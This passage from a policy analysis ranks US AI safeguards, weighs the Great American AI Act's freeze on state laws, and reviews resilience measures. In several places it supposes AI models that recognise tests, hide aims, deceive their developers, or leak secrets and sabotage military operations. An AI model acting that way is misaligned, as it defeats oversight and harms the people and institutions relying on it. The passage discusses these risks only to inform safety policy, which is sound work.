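| Information on training and internal use | Models that never reach the public | Yes, because officials cannot ask to test a model they have not heard of | Months | Some staff time, and a new target for spies |
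| Government expertise | Little by itself | Yes, all four | Six months to two years, and longer for reputation | No delay, and it helps officials measure the lead |

Government expertise should be the first safeguard to preserve. Suppose the other four safeguards together give officials a 60% chance of hearing about a dangerous model, and that once they hear, skilled officials respond well half the time and unskilled ones a tenth of the time. The chance of a good response is then 30% with expertise and 6% without it. Losing one of the other safeguards might reduce the chance of hearing about the model to 50%, which would lower the chance of a good response only to 25%. Expertise cannot replace the other safeguards, but it is the most damaging one to lose alone, it is slow to rebuild, and keeping it does not delay any model.

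Information on training and internal use comes second because a misaligned agent could do a lot of harm before release. Kahn reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work.

Whistleblower protection is a close third. It is the best defence against a company that hides what it knows, but it works only if somebody notices the danger and is willing to risk their career.

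Incident reporting comes fourth, mainly because the current duty is so narrow that losing it would do little harm. A duty that covered any loss of control would rank second, since officials would learn about actual failures as well as plans.

Testing before release comes last because it delays models and the models may recognise the tests. A government can test models without delaying their release and still keep much of the value of testing, including the record of how successive models change.

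Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, lists the other four (incident reporting, whistleblower protection, transparency duties and funding for the testing centre) among policies that would not significantly burden innovation. He works on AI safety, so he is not neutral, but he also takes seriously the worry that early state rules could harm innovation and become hard to remove.

New evidence could change this order. If researchers found a reliable way to detect hidden aims, perhaps by reading them from a model's internal workings, testing would move to the top and a month's delay would be a small loss. Proof that a company had deliberately hidden a dangerous model would move whistleblower protection above information from the company. Government expertise would rank lower if trustworthy AI tools could do most of the analysis, or if political appointees routinely suppressed what the experts found.

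### The Great American AI Act

Congress has considered a trade that affects almost all of these safeguards. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It offered federal duties in return for a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

The draft's federal provisions were substantial. It authorised $100 million a year for the testing centre, ten times what it receives, and gave the centre power to write rules and license auditors. Large developers would have needed an outside audit within a year and every six months after that. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws and finds that developers would have had to report some incidents that harmed nobody. But the draft left out the states' category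 for models that deceive their developers, the one most closely connected to misalignment. It also gave developers 15 days to report incidents, longer than New York and Illinois allow.

Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judges that it would do more harm than good as written. He faults the federal duties because the whistleblower section protected only reports of lawbreaking and a developer might have been free to ignore an auditor's recommendations. His main objection is to the freeze. He expects that courts would apply it to any law that companies could satisfy only by changing how they develop models, which might include some child-safety rules for chatbots. It would also have stopped states from passing stronger laws from 2027 through 2029, as the dangers became harder to deny.

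His verdict depends on how likely states were to pass stronger laws, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the federal duties would prevent 4 units of harm a year if the Commerce Department ran them well and 1 if it ran them badly, with an even chance of each. The expected benefit is then 7.5 units over three years. If the existing state laws prevent 1 unit a year, the freeze would lose 3, leaving a net gain of 4.5. Stronger state laws might have prevented another 1, 3 and 5 units in the three years, or 9 in total. The trade is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that states would have passed them is below 50%.

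The states have passed frontier laws much more easily than Congress has, so Bullock has good reason to put that chance higher. But the calculation leaves out what a stronger testing centre would do after the freeze ended. Bullock himself argues that the federal government cannot build this expertise in days or even months and should start as soon as possible. If the most dangerous models arrive before 2030, the freeze would stop the states from legislating when it mattered most. If they arrive later, a well-funded centre would be ready for them, and the states could legislate again.

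Because expertise matters most, the draft was closer to a good bargain than the phrase "net-negative" suggests. It would probably have been one if it had limited the freeze to the state safety laws it replaced and protected employees who report dangers that break no law. Bullock says the first change would be a very reasonable compromise, and his *AI Federalism* had already argued that Congress should override state laws only on subjects where it sets a federal policy. Trahan's office signalled that it might accept the second change.

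### Measures that help in both scenarios

Some policies avoid much of the trade-off. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States try to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, rather than try to win the race to AGI or restrict its pace. It would do this by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They took the idea from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, such as missiles that could survive a surprise attack and so made one less tempting.

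If a country can withstand being a few months behind, a small lead matters less. In the four-scenario example, halving the gain when rivalry binds lowers the limit on C from 4.1 to 2.3, which makes repeal harder to justify. Resilience may also reduce C, because a power network that can withstand Chinese hackers is better protected against a rogue agent. The case for repeal might then be about as strong as before, but both dangers would be smaller.

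The Rideout strategy is mainly a response to rival states, and would not reveal a hidden aim in an American model. It could add to that danger if the military built its new defences with AI that nobody had tested for misalignment. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US military already runs AI models on classified networks and that its GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users. A misaligned model there could leak secrets or sabotage an operation, as a disloyal employee could. Existing security programmes are designed for people, so they may not cover such a model.

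Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the setting where the government will use it, monitoring it continuously, and limiting the harm it could do if both measures failed. They caution that models which misbehave in experiments may not do so in real use. Still, their argument means repeal can also do harm in a rivalry scenario. If that harm reduced the gain from 2 to 1.5 when rivalry binds, the limit on C would fall from 4.1 to 3.2.

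RAND researchers concerned with competition have reached similar conclusions. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, urge officials to look for practical steps that both reduce risk and make the country more competitive. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, wants resilience and risk management at the centre of national AI strategy. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, a simulated crisis that Predd and colleagues describe, participants prioritised rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, stronger critical infrastructure and a detailed response plan, all of which they thought the government needed before a crisis began.

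A government can also prepare to slow down without committing to it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests deciding in advance when automated AI research would become too dangerous. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to work that made further automation safer. An immediate pause by American companies alone would be a large sacrifice if rivalry were the main danger. Setting the threshold and hiring people who can tell when a company has crossed it would reduce the American lead only slightly. Without that preparation, the government might be unable to carry out a later decision to slow down.
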